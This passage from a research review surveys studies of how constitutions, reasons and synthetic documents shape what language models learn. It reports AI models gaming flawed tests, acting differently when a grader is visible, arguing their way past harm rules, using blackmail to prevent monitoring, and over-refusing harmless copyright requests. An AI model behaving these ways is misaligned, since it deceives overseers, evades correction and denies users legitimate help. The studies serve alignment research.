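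where *s*(*f*) is roughly the share of the model's choices that fit the theory, the sum runs over all three theories, and τ is a constant that determines how strongly the formula magnifies differences. The three scores always add up to 1. The score for utilitarianism rose from 0.207 to 0.964, but this doesn't mean that the model chose the utilitarian option in 96 per cent of the dilemmas. Deontology rose from 0.207 to 0.657. Virtue ethics started at 0.586, and training only lowered it.

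These are the best scores from any point in training, and the researchers selected them using the test dilemmas themselves, which inflates the results. The deontological score peaked halfway through the 150 training steps and then declined.

The model may also have learned something simpler than a moral theory. In the dilemma about the wounded enemy, the deontological option is to refuse to kill him. If many of the other dilemmas follow the same pattern, a model that always favoured refusing would seem fairly deontological. A model that always favoured the first option might too, because that was the deontological choice in 74.7 per cent of the dataset's evaluation scenarios. *MoralReason* has no copy of the model trained to choose by an arbitrary feature of the options, such as which is shorter. Such a copy would show how much of the gain requires moral reasoning.

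A model's behavior can also be inconsistent with what it says about a situation. Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on small sets of examples to play economic games as either a "rational" or a "moral" agent. The two agents behaved quite differently. Their moves mostly fitted their stated beliefs about the other player, but both sometimes made moves those beliefs didn't support.

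### Belief and rote

1a3orn warns against assuming that the Catholic and Gramenist results also apply to commercial chatbots. The results show that a model can act on beliefs it has learned to assert when someone deliberately teaches it a coherent outlook. Developers usually want refusals for a mixture of reasons, including corporate caution, worries about AI safety and real ethical concerns. 1a3orn suspects that many refusals trained this way are rote and have no ethical core.

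That is an opinion about models that 1a3orn didn't test, but there is some evidence of how refusals could become rote. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared safety training that uses stock refusal statements with training on the rationale alone. Models trained with the stock statements mistakenly refused harmless requests more often. Even a neutral stock opening that didn't mention safety had this effect. The study's explanation is that a regular opening encourages the model to associate refusal with superficial features of the request, such as particular words.

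The same thing could have happened to some extent in 1a3orn's experiments, where the non-moral refusals were partly formulaic. The model that declined to help with a monoculture lawn may have connected the request with the doctrine, or it may have reacted to the word "monoculture", which its training answers repeatedly condemned. Testing it on requests where the word appears but the objection doesn't apply would help distinguish these explanations. For example, a Gramenist preacher might want a description of a monoculture lawn to use as a warning in a sermon.

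## Same rules, different reasons

The four constitutions that Del Pinal and colleagues compared differed in both the behavior they required and the reasons they gave for it, so a difference between two of the resulting models could come from either. To isolate the effect of the reasons, researchers have to keep the rules the same and change only the justification. Li, Wichers and colleagues, who introduced model spec midtraining, did this with preferences about cheese, which imply nothing about other subjects without a stated reason.

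### One list of cheeses, two values

Li, Wichers and colleagues trained one model on synthetic documents that based a set of cheese preferences on affordability, and another on documents that based the same preferences on loyalty to America. They then fine-tuned both models on identical examples preferring six cheeses to six others. The favourites are mild cheddar, American cheese, cream cheese, low-moisture mozzarella, Colby and Monterey Jack, and the disliked cheeses are European ones such as Roquefort, Stilton and Parmigiano-Reggiano. The favourites tend to be both cheap and American, so the examples fit either value. After the fine-tuning, each model generalised to the value in its own documents. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) reused the same lists of cheeses.

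The examples left a question open, as they do with "grue", and the documents settled it. Whether a rule is arbitrary therefore depends on what the learner believes, not only on what the examples contain, as in the dispute about the widow's fish in Bhubaneswar. An experimenter who wants to use cheese preferences as an arbitrary control has to make sure nothing else in the training explains them.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tried the same idea on a larger scale, in an invented world that a model could have learned little about in pretraining. An AI clerk assigns trading voyages to ships' crews. In one set of documents, clerks maximise profit by choosing the crew with the lowest quote. In the other, they apply a charter that never mentions cost. A crew qualifies if it has the necessary skill and any required specialty and has made fewer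 than three voyages that week. The voyage goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year, and further clauses settle ties. A model that was given neither aim planned the titles, audiences and summaries for both sets, so the documents were alike in most other respects.

The researchers trained two versions of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, each on 190 million tokens about one of the two aims. They then trained both versions on 8,192 sample assignments in which the two aims lead to the same crew. In tests where the aims conflict, the version trained on text about the charter chose the charter's crew 90 per cent of the time, and the version trained on text about profit chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. The charter version still chose the charter's crew when the researchers raised that crew's price.

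The model learned to follow the loosely egalitarian charter about as reliably as it learned to pursue profit, so there is no sign here that a fairer-sounding aim has an advantage. The effect isn't universal. The smallest model in the study, with 4 billion parameters, behaved the same whatever it had read, and even in GLM-4.5-Air, a small share of contrary examples during fine-tuning could reverse the choice.

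A reason should be most useful where nobody has demonstrated what to do, but the results there were weaker. In a second experiment, the sample assignments openly favoured the charter but covered only five of its seven clauses. The other two appeared only in the documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two clauses 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a control given unrelated documents. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. When Baines and colleagues replaced the documents' worked examples of the two clauses with an equal amount of general description, the gains shrank in both models.

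The documents had said that the clerk's defining goal was to apply the charter exactly. A clerk who had adopted that goal would apply all seven clauses, including the two that never came up in practice. The models seem to have learned something less general, which required examples of each clause. Another experiment, with an invented programming language called "Python 4", gave a similar result. As models trained on code that followed four of the language's rules, they became less likely to follow four others that they had only read about.

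The method of fine-tuning also mattered. Baines and colleagues gave another Gemma model the same kind of ambiguous assignments, either as demonstrations or as tasks with a reward for the right choice. With demonstrations, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34 per cent over the control. With rewards, and without written reasoning, the difference was 8 per cent, and every version tended to choose the cheapest crew. A version that reasoned in writing often discussed the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheaper crew anyway.

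Researchers can also vary the explanation for bad behaviour. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), O'Brien, Young and colleagues train a base model on documents about AIs that behave unsafely in one marked mode and normally everywhere else, with commentary that attributes the bad conduct to the mode. They then fine-tune the model to give risky advice in that mode. For comparison, they train other copies on documents in which the marker means something different. The design resembles the class control for insecure code, except that the model learns in advance what the answers mean. According to Baines and colleagues, the study found that such documents can influence which properties spread from later training, but that the results are sensitive to the training settings and to cues in the context.

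### Reasons compared with more detail

The cheese experiment shows that a reason can direct what a model learns. Li, Wichers and colleagues also tested whether reasons make a model interpret its rules more faithfully. A set of rules with reasons is usually longer and more specific than a bare list, so any improvement might come from the extra detail. To control for this, they compared three versions matched in tokens: the bare rules, the rules with the values behind them, and the rules broken down into more subrules. They measured how often a model reinterpreted its own rules to justify breaking them.

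| Version of the rules | Self-serving misreading, one model (per cent) | Self-serving misreading, other model (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rules | 20 | 6 |
| Rules with more subrules | 12 | 2 |
| Rules with reasons | 2 | 0 |

In the first model, subrules reduced misreading by 8 points and reasons reduced it by 18. Extra detail accounts for nearly half of that improvement, and the remaining 10 points are the best estimate of what reasons added. In the second model, the gap between reasons and subrules is only 2 points, which could be chance unless the number of test cases was very large, so the evidence for reasons in this comparison comes mostly from the first model.

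The shoplifting rule shows how a reason could help. Suppose a user says he only means to borrow a coat for the weekend, and the model treats borrowing as different from taking. A subrule about borrowing would settle that case, but not one where the user wants to swap price labels. The reason for the rule, that the shopkeeper loses out, covers both cases without anyone having listed them, as a value should. However, the measure can't establish that the models had a value, because it counts only cases where a model gives an argument for getting around a rule. A model that broke the rule without giving one would look faithful.

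Independent tests support the broader claim that reading about the rules first improves behaviour. Baines and colleagues re-tested models that Li, Wichers and colleagues had released, using simulated tasks in which an AI agent has an opportunity to do harm. Qwen3's misbehaviour rate was 51 per cent before fine-tuning, 14 per cent after fine-tuning on demonstrations that included reasoning, and 11 per cent after training on documents about the rules and then on the demonstrations. For Qwen2.5, the corresponding rates were 67, 48 and 3 per cent. These results are close to the published ones.

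The documents made a very large difference to Qwen2.5 and a small one to Qwen3. But they contained both the rules and the reasons, so we can't tell from the re-test how much each contributed. Anthropic's researchers have also reported that explaining the reasons behind rules can improve how a model's training generalises.

### Five rules under three motivations

Khursheed and colleagues tested whether the reasons given for rules make a difference and found very little effect. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an openly available reasoning model from OpenAI with 20 billion parameters, on three constitutions containing the same five rules. The rules were to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer the listed cheeses and favour America. The last two are arbitrary in the sense used here, and the original model rarely showed either preference.

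The "bare" constitution states the rules without giving reasons. The "assigned" one says the rules bind the model because its constitution assigns them, and that a rule binds just as firmly when the model cannot see its point. The "value-grounded" one derives the other four rules from loyalty to America.

| | Bare | Assigned | Value-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why avoid harm? | No reason | The constitution assigns the rule | The world will adopt American AI only if it trusts it |
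| Why be honest? | No reason | The constitution assigns the rule | Americans who get the truth can outcompete foreign rivals |
| Why prefer the listed cheeses? | No reason | The lists are assignments | The favourites support American production |
| What if a disliked cheese's production moved to Wisconsin? | Not addressed | The preference stays as it is | The model's view of the cheese should rise |

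Each version of the model trained on 25 million tokens of synthetic documents about its constitution and then on 5,104 questions with answers. About two-fifths of the questions triggered one of the rules, and the rest were math and programming problems. In the last stage, a judge model rewarded answers that were helpful and followed the constitution.

All three versions learned the preferences. They almost always chose the listed cheese over a disliked one and an American company over a foreign one, but they gave different reasons. Asked to recommend either Époisses or Monterey Jack to a friend, all of them chose Monterey Jack. The assigned version's reason was that Rule 3 of its constitution required it. The value-grounded version's reason was keeping money and jobs in America, and the bare version's was a liking for mild cheese that melts well.

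The last of these answers broke the bare constitution, which tells the model not to base its preference on taste or texture. The constitution gave no reason for the preference, so the model apparently used an ordinary one. Leaving the reason out of a rule evidently doesn't guarantee that the model won't supply its own.

The other two explanations are weaker evidence than they look. In the last stage of training, some prompts asked the assigned and value-grounded versions why they behaved as they did, and the judge rewarded the reason given in the constitution. A model could learn that reason simply as the answer to that type of question. The table's last row suggests a better test, since the assigned and value-grounded constitutions lead to opposite predictions about a Roquefort made in Wisconsin. But the preference test used only the twelve listed cheeses, unmodified, and every version should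 answer alike on those.

The versions did differ on a modified harmful-agent test. The original model took harmful actions in 2.4 per cent of samples, the value-grounded version in 3.7, the bare version in 6.5 and the assigned version in 9.6. Chance could explain the value-grounded version's increase, but not the other two. These results slightly favour grounding the rules in values, but all three versions did worse than the original model.

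The versions differed more on the eight open-ended questions from the insecure-code study. A judge flagged 1 per cent of the original model's answers as subtly misaligned, 15 per cent of the assigned version's, 32.5 per cent of the bare version's and 40.5 per cent of the value-grounded version's. Of the 81 flagged answers from the value-grounded version, 74 were politically sensitive. Khursheed and colleagues read the answers and thought the judge was too strict when a model expressed a pro-American stance in reply to questions such as what it would do as ruler of the world, so they left this measure out of their main results.

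Those political answers do, however, help show how far a lesson spreads. Under all three constitutions, the model should favour America, but only one makes loyalty to America the basis of everything else, and the model trained on that one brought up the subject most often. Excluding the political answers, it had 7 flagged answers out of 200, while the bare version had 29. The chosen value seems to have spread into answers about other things, much as it did in the cheese experiment.

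### When later training rewarded breaking the rules

Khursheed and colleagues then trained the models further, rewarding them for breaking the rule against harm or the rule against gaming evaluations. The models learned to break the rules under every constitution the researchers tried. The bare, assigned and value-grounded versions ended up about equally willing to give harmful answers. For gaming evaluations, the researchers compared only the assigned and value-grounded versions, and the difference was no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

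The constitutions slowed the learning of harmful answers at first, but a version trained on the bare rules without the harm rule was slowed by about as much. Since including the rule made no clear difference, it isn't surprising that giving a reason for it didn't either.

In 92 per cent of their harmful answers, the trained versions argued in their written reasoning that their rules did not apply. One model dismissed a makeshift blade as "just a small weapon". The original model, after the same further training, argued this way in only 34 per cent of its harmful answers and often gave no justification. The value-grounded version reinterpreted its harm rule about as often as the others, and in the same way. So reasons did not prevent this fault here, though they had nearly eliminated it in the earlier study by Li, Wichers and colleagues.

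Of the two arbitrary preferences, the one for the listed cheeses mostly survived the further training, while the broader one for America often eroded. This also happened in control runs that did not reward breaking any rule. In one set of controls, the models still chose the listed cheese 90 to nearly 100 per cent of the time, but ended up choosing American companies anywhere from 19 to 89 per cent of the time. There were exceptions, such as a run of the assigned version in which the cheese preference dropped to 46 per cent.

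No constitution consistently preserved the model's preferences better than the others. This is odd for the value-grounded version, because its constitution describes the taste in cheese as a minor expression of loyalty to America. If the model had preferred Colby to Stilton for that reason, the cheese preference should have weakened along with the loyalty. It mostly didn't, which suggests that the model had learned the twelve names as a list, much like rule lookup, whatever reason it gave when asked.

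Another possible explanation is that twelve fixed names are easier to retain than a general attitude towards companies. Later training in ordinary helpfulness may also discourage the model from recommending a supplier because of its nationality, while hardly any of that training concerns cheese. Either way, the narrow arbitrary rule was more durable than the broad one that was supposed to support it.

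### Why the studies disagree

The simplest explanation is that loyalty to America is a poor reason for avoiding harm. Under the value-grounded constitution, the model refuses to help with a crime mainly because American AI would lose the world's trust. A model could easily conclude that one answer to one user won't affect that trust, whereas harm to the victim is part of every case. A constitution that derived the same rules from concern for the people affected might have held up better. Khursheed and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may depend on the constitutions they chose.

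The model may also have already learned reasons for the bare rules about harm and honesty. Pretraining text contains many explanations of why people shouldn't hurt or deceive each other, and gpt-oss-20b had been through OpenAI's own safety training. Omitting an explanation from a constitution doesn't remove it from the model, and adding one based on national advantage might compete with a better one. Of the five bare rules, only the cheese rule really lacked a reason, and the model's behaviour on the twelve cheeses could not reveal the difference between having a reason and lacking one.

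There was also less room for reasons to reduce harmful actions. The original gpt-oss-20b took them in 2.4 per cent of samples in the agent test, while the Qwen models started above 50 per cent on a similar one. Khursheed and colleagues also trained on each constitution only once, so they could have missed a moderate effect, and a difference such as the one between 3.7 and 9.6 per cent could be due to chance.

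The training methods differed too. Li, Wichers and colleagues taught their models with documents and demonstrations, then tested them without further training. Khursheed and colleagues added a stage that rewarded following the constitution and another that rewarded breaking it. The charter experiment suggests that this matters, since reading about the charter made far less difference under rewards than under demonstrations. A reward depends only on the answer, so a model can earn it without using the reason it has read about.

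These explanations are compatible, and no experiment has yet separated them. It would help to run the three constitutions with an ethical grounding value on one of the Qwen models and to measure misreading before and after training that rewards it.

The studies also disagree less than they seem to, because they tested different effects of giving a model a reason. In the cheese and charter experiments, the reason reliably determined which of several lessons the model drew from ambiguous examples. Khursheed and colleagues tested whether a reason makes a model keep following an unambiguous rule when another behavior is rewarded more. A reason could have the first effect without the second.

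### Content and framing

Even where explained rules work better, the cause may not be the explanation but the amount of text the model reads about the subject, or a more effective tone. The subtitle of *Constitutional Midtraining*, by Cho, Tice and colleagues (2026), attributes the improvement to "content presence", which emphasises what the documents contain. Baines and colleagues summarise the paper's results as positive in several settings but weaker when the model has to resist active pressure or a conflict after fine-tuning.

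If content is what matters, we would expect a model to gain from reading about a rule and its application, and the text's justification for the rule to matter less. The charter experiment points the same way. Documents with worked examples of a clause helped more than an equal amount of description, though both presented the clause as part of the same objective. The importance of content would also explain why the three American constitutions, which had the same rules, produced models that were alike on most tests. It can explain the original cheese result, where models diverged despite having the same rules, only if reasons can count as content too. They do when they give the model information about something the rules leave open, as the affordability documents did.

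*Beyond Creed* (Zhang, 2026) examined framing more directly. Developers sometimes suppose that a model will stick to its rules more firmly if they are part of its identity. Zhang gave a larger model twelve safety rules in different wordings, had it answer the same requests under each wording, and fine-tuned three small models on the answers. Each training set had 130 examples, mostly refusals.

The "constitutional" wording is a plain list of prohibitions. The "creed" wording presents them as the commandments of an invented saint, whose followers carry a "Borrowed Spark". In the creed, for example, making weapons would return flame to darkness and betray the assistant's nature. A third training set used the same creed but replaced some ordinary questions with ones about what the assistant is and believes. The last wording, "non-identity", is based on professional responsibility, and in it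 the assistant will stay away from weapons because safety requires it.

Zhang tested the models on 320 requests from HarmBench. The table gives the percentage they refused.

| Training answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.8 | 50.9 | 59.4 | 56.0 |
| Constitutional | 64.1 | 52.8 | 61.3 | 59.4 |
| Creed | 67.8 | 57.5 | 62.8 | 62.7 |
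| Creed with questions about identity | 63.7 | 54.1 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Non-identity | 74.4 | 76.9 | 74.1 | 75.1 |

The non-identity answers produced the most refusals in all three models, so a model doesn't need an explanation of its own nature to learn to refuse. Adding questions about identity to the creed lowered refusals in Llama and Gemma and made no detectable difference in Qwen. Scores varied by about a point at most across repeated Llama runs with the creed and with the non-identity answers, so the gap between the two is unlikely to be due to chance.

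Zhang attributes the result to the wording of the training answers, which were shorter and more direct in the non-identity set. But the versions of the rules also differ in the reasons they give. The plain list gives none. The non-identity list gives a short, sensible reason for 11 of its 12 rules, such as that people deserve control over their personal boundaries. The creed's reasons are mystical. Ranking the versions by the quality of their reasons gives the same order as ranking them by refusal rate. Someone who believes that reasons matter could therefore cite this study as support, although Zhang didn't design it to test that.

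The claim would be shaky. The small models trained on the answers, and the reasons in the lists only partly shaped those answers. In one training request, a user with heart problems asks whether to drink 10 or 15 energy drinks a day. The answer written under the plain list already explains that caffeine can raise blood pressure and disturb the heart's rhythm. The answer under the creed cites the commandments, and the non-identity answer says bluntly that such an amount could be life-threatening. All three give the user a reason to stop. To isolate the effect of the reasons in the lists, one could keep the non-identity list and delete only the sentence that justifies each rule.

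It's also doubtful that a higher refusal rate means better judgement. The non-identity training made Qwen refuse 47 more requests than the original model did, and 34 of those were requests to reproduce copyrighted material, which none of the twelve rules mentions. Some of Gemma's copyright refusals were actually confused requests for the user to supply the text. The model may have extended the rule against illegal acts to copyright, or it may have become more likely to refuse in general. Zhang cites unchanged scores on two tests of knowledge and reasoning as evidence against excessive refusal, but a model has little reason to refuse multiple-choice questions about science and history.

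## Whether trained rules survive later training against them

Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for breaking rules they had just learned, and the models stopped following the rules regardless of the reasons given for them. Most later training opposes what a model has learned less directly, but there is a lot of it. After teaching a model to behave well, developers usually reward it for solving math and coding problems, and customers may fine-tune it again for their own purposes. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that a character shaped by instruction-tuning may not stay stable under reward training, which can use as much computing power as pretraining.

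### What survival would show

Suppose researchers take the copy that learned the grounded shop rule and train it on 200 new examples in which it helps people steal from bookshops. If the copy stored separate responses, the new examples should replace its responses about bookshops and leave the rest unchanged. If all its refusals depend on a concern for the people who lose out, the new examples conflict with everything else this concern supports. The copy might then learn them slowly, treat them as exceptions, or go back to refusing once the new training stops.

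A connected value is also vulnerable to wider change than separate responses are, because training that succeeds in changing the underlying concern will change every behaviour that depends on it, much as fine-tuning on a few thousand pieces of insecure code changed GPT-4o's answers about politics and money. So either unusual resistance to training or an unusually wide change in behaviour could be evidence of a value. Lookup predicts a local change, but so does a value with a memorised exception.

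Survival is ambiguous too, because a habit also persists if later training doesn't involve it, as may have happened with the cheese preference in Khursheed and colleagues' models. Survival is therefore good evidence only when a comparison model lost the behaviour after the same later training.

### Later training on unrelated tasks

A trained outlook that disappears when nothing contradicts it is unlikely to have been a firmly held value. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), Korbak and colleagues tested whether this happens, using a model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 synthetic documents, about 340 million tokens, in which fictional AIs face a temptation and choose the aligned action. They trained a second copy on the same amount of text about AIs that choose the misaligned action, and a third on neither set. The documents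 came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how writing about AI affects the behaviour of models trained on it.

All three copies went through the same further training in mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training. The researchers then tested them with multiple-choice questions about scenarios like those in the documents. The copy trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did best, and the one trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did worst. The gap was smaller on questions drawn from a textbook on AI safety.

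On seven tests in ordinary chat, the copies with the good and bad documents mostly scored similarly, with two exceptions. The copy with the good documents was less inclined to blackmail, but the copy with the bad documents did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. When the models acted as agents, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

The good documents roughly correspond to a grounded lesson and the bad ones to an inverted lesson, with the third copy as a control. Both copies trained on documents scored at least as well in chat as the control, so training on documents about misaligned AIs did no harm there and sometimes helped. OpenAI's researchers suggest that either kind of document may have made alignment a more prominent topic for the model. If the documents had taught a value, the good and bad ones should have shifted behaviour in opposite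 directions. That difference survived only on questions close to the training material, which suggests that the lesson was narrow.

"Survived" may be too strong a word, however. The documents may never have affected how the model behaves as an agent, in which case the later training had no effect there to remove. The later training also raised scores on every chat test except blackmail as it went on, although its problems were about mathematics and code.

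The amount of training text may also matter. *Alignment Pretraining* cites work on "alignment elasticity", the finding that models resist further training and revert to tendencies they learned in pretraining. If that is right, a model could lose what it learned from a few hundred million tokens added late, and the same material might have a longer-lasting effect if it were added earlier or in larger quantities. Baines and colleagues cite work by Anthropic's researchers, who found that some effects of training on documents about a constitution can persist through later reward training.

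### A small share of contrary examples

Baines and colleagues again fine-tuned the versions of GLM-4.5-Air that had read about the charter or about profit, using assignments for the trading clerk from the invented world. This time, they replaced 164 of the 8,192 ambiguous assignments, or 2 per cent, with ones where the aims conflict and the clerk's choice goes against what the model had read.

| What the model had read about | Followed that aim after ambiguous examples (per cent) | Followed it after 2 per cent contrary examples (per cent) |
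|---|---|---|
| The charter | 90 | 13 |
| Profit | 92 | 46 |

The contrary examples totalled 45,000 or 80,000 tokens (the paper gives both figures), so the model had been trained on thousands of times as much text supporting the charter. In three models of different sizes, changing the mix of examples affected behaviour more than even large changes in the amount of such text.

The other 98 per cent of the examples also mattered, although this looks like a stored response being overwritten. They fit profit as well as the charter, so "choose the cheapest crew" accounts for all 8,192 examples, whereas "apply the charter" needs 164 exceptions. A learner that fits a single rule to its training data would switch to profit, however much text about the charter it had been trained on. Networks can memorise exceptions while learning a main pattern, as the experiments with partly random labels showed,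 but these exceptions formed a pattern of their own.

The same reasoning may explain why the profit version resisted later training better. To follow the examples, it had to switch from comparing prices to the charter's much longer procedure. Baines and colleagues also acknowledge that pretraining may give models some leaning towards profit. The profit aim was therefore simpler and more familiar, and nothing suggests it was more of a value than the charter.

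Inference from the examples can't be the full explanation, though. In another mixture, 80 per cent of the examples were ambiguous, 10 per cent favoured the charter and 10 per cent favoured profit. With the evidence evenly balanced, what each version had read should have determined its aim, but both aims weakened.

Some of the charter's influence may have remained. Before training on the 2 per cent of contrary examples, price made little difference to how often the charter version chose the charter's crew. Afterwards, it chose that crew less often the more its price exceeded the cheapest one. The model may have come to weigh the charter against cost, or it may have been aiming only for the lowest price and making more mistakes when two prices were close.

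The model's statements about the charter hardly changed. In ordinary conversation, the version that now mostly chose the cheapest crew could still recall the clauses, and it stated a preference for following rules over making a profit about as often as the version that followed them. The knowledge and the endorsement survived but no longer determined the choice of crew, so anyone who tested persistence by interview would have wrongly concluded that the charter still governed that choice. This is close to what lookup predicts, with one set of responses for assigning voyages and another for talking about them.

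Most of these results come from a single training run per condition, in one artificial task.

### Beneficial traits under harmful fine-tuning

The best evidence for resistance to later training comes from training by reward. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5 per cent of an OpenAI model's usual reward training with difficult conversations about health, law, business and other subjects. Responses earned reward for traits such as truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm.

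The training generalised widely. On 44 of 53 tests built independently of the training data, the model beat a baseline that had received the same amount of ordinary reward training. When the researchers limited the special conversations to health, the model still did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health, with an average gain of 11.3 percentage points across all 19. When they used the full set of conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness and following instructions, the resulting model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests. The effect therefore depended on what the researchers rewarded, not on the conversations alone.

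Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice, which directly contradicts the traits. They trained a model from before the reward stage the same way. The table shows how far each model's score fell.

| Test | Fall without reward training | Fall after training on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
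| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's model spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trained model's advantage averages about 0.07 on the two health tests and 0.26 on the three broader tests. This model learned to give worse medical advice much as the other model did, but the damage spread far less to other subjects.

Fine-tuning on bad medical advice lowered the other model's scores outside medicine a good deal, so the trained model's good scores there cannot be explained by the advice being irrelevant to them. Something in the trained model kept the effect mostly within medicine. Separate stored responses would not obviously do this, but a well-established character could, much as a decent person can pick up one bad professional habit. However, a value that covered medicine should have protected the medical answers better.

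It isn't clear that the beneficial traits caused the difference between the models, because the comparison model had gone through no reward training. Jagadeesh and colleagues say that intensive reward training of any kind might entrench aligned behaviour. The copy trained only on ordinary tasks would have been the right comparison, but they did not use it here.

They did use it in a related test, which put pressure on the models through instructions instead of further training. When the models were told to play a character who gives misleading medical guidance, the ordinary copy's score on a set of health and mental-health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144 (64 per cent), while the score of the copy trained on beneficial traits fell from 0.455 to about 0.336 (26 per cent). An instruction to be careful and helpful raised both scores by nearly the same amount.

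So the traits didn't make the model harder to steer in general. It resisted mainly when instructions pushed it towards harm, as one would expect of a value rather than a rigid habit. But fine-tuning changes the network itself, which instructions don't, so resistance to instructions is only indirect evidence of resistance to fine-tuning. The trained model had also become somewhat more cautious, refusing 2.7 per cent of the time in everyday conversations, compared with 1.5 per cent for the ordinary copy.

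### Rewards for cheating

Training against a good rule is especially likely when a model learns to code, because some automatic tests reward solutions that cheat. Earlier work found that models that learn to cheat like this can become broadly misaligned. In an early demonstration by Anthropic, training a model on documents that only discussed Claude's tendency to cheat made it cheat either more or less often.

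Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to use documents to change what cheating means to a model. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents (about 200 million tokens) that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix flaws in their tests. Then they rewarded the model on 103 coding problems with faulty tests. This training rewarded the cheating that the documents excused, so it did not contradict the new belief. If the model understood cheating through that belief, learning to cheat should have given it no reason to think badly of its own character.

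Before the reward training, the belief seemed secure. The model stated it when asked directly, applied it to related tasks and defended it in debate. It also judged its own cheating more favourably than the original model did.

Yet the models became more misaligned once they had learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny averaged ten measures, including whether a model would frame a colleague or use blackmail to prevent monitoring. The four runs that began with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Nine scores can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, and only one puts the four highest in the group of four, which gives the reported *p* of 0.008.

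The same excuse worked when the researchers put it in the prompt during the reward training. Models told that cheating was acceptable in this case learned to cheat, but ended up about as well aligned as models that never learned to cheat. (Another team found no measurable benefit from such prompts with other models.) The documents had changed what the model said and how it judged particular cases, but not what it inferred from its own cheating.

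Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to override a connection the model already made between cheating and bad character. To test this, they wrote other documents linking cheating to particular ethical stances, a connection the model did not already make. Models trained on those documents did adopt the stances after learning to cheat. The cheese experiment also created a new connection, which may be why a modest amount of text was enough.

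On this view, an association from the model's earlier training survived 200 million tokens written to break it. That favours the persona account, in which a cheat is a recognisable sort of character. It also puts the implanted belief somewhere between rule lookup and a value, because the belief spread to related questions but didn't control what the model learned next.

The documents may also have made matters worse for other reasons. Models given the documents learned to cheat sooner, often within 10 to 15 of the 24 training steps, so they may have spent more of the training cheating. They were already somewhat misaligned before that training began, mainly on the monitoring test, although the difference between the groups remained when the researchers left that test out. One sample document opens with a boat-racing program that drove in circles to collect points. It presents this as a warning,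 then praises the search for such loopholes. A model given thousands of texts like this could learn the intended excuse, but also more about why people distrust cheating.

Cheating doesn't always spread so far. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst flawed tasks they could find. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated often and inventively. But outside graded work it behaved no worse than the regular model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It went along with such requests only when the setting made clear that a grader would score it.

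Hacker Opus's ordinary ethics may have survived because they were firmly established, or because the training used only graded tasks and never involved them. The effect of a visible grader makes the first explanation less plausible. Concern for the victims of an attack shouldn't depend on whether anyone is awarding points, so when a grader was visible, either the concern was weak or the desire for a high score was stronger. Llama's cheating was also confined to coding problems, yet it became misaligned much more widely, and the two experiments differ in too many ways to say why.

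Questioning Hacker Opus would not have revealed the change. *RL creates split personas* quotes a passage saying that the model did not seem aware of its tendency to cheat.

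## What changes inside the model and in how it describes itself

A model's statements about itself don't always reflect what training has changed, so researchers also look for changes in its internal states. If fine-tuning only teaches the model new answers to familiar requests, the internal changes should differ from one kind of request to another. If it changes the model's character, they should be similar wherever the model misbehaves, whatever the training was about.

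### Activations and directions

While a model processes a text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called its activations. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an Alibaba model discussed below, has 48 layers and uses 5,120 numbers per token in each layer. If we treat such a list as the coordinates of a point, a direction is a fixed pattern of change across the numbers. Moving the activations along a direction can change a recognisable property of what the model writes next, such as how sarcastic it is.

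To find the direction for a trait, researchers collect activations from answers that show the trait and from answers that don't, average each group, and subtract one average from the other:

*v* = mean activations (trait present) − mean activations (trait absent)

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the result a persona vector and notes that the procedure can start from nothing more than a description of the trait in words. To strengthen or weaken the trait, researchers add a multiple of the vector to the activations *h* while the model is writing:

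*h′* = *h* + α*v*

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. Removing a direction altogether is a different operation, called projection. Suppose a model had only two numbers per token, which averaged (4, 2) in cruel answers and (0, 2) in kind ones. The vector for cruelty would be the difference, (4, 0). If the activations for a new answer are (3, 6), subtracting the whole vector gives (−1, 6), whose first number overshoots the kind answers' average of 0. Projection sets the component along the vector to zero, which leaves (0, 6).

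Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted vectors for traits including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that these vectors produce the corresponding behaviour, and that training data, system prompts and examples in a conversation can all shift a model along them. Telling a model to be evil therefore changes it in partly the same way as fine-tuning that makes it evil. The vector for evil breaks down into components for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which are active on pretraining text that contains them.

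### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

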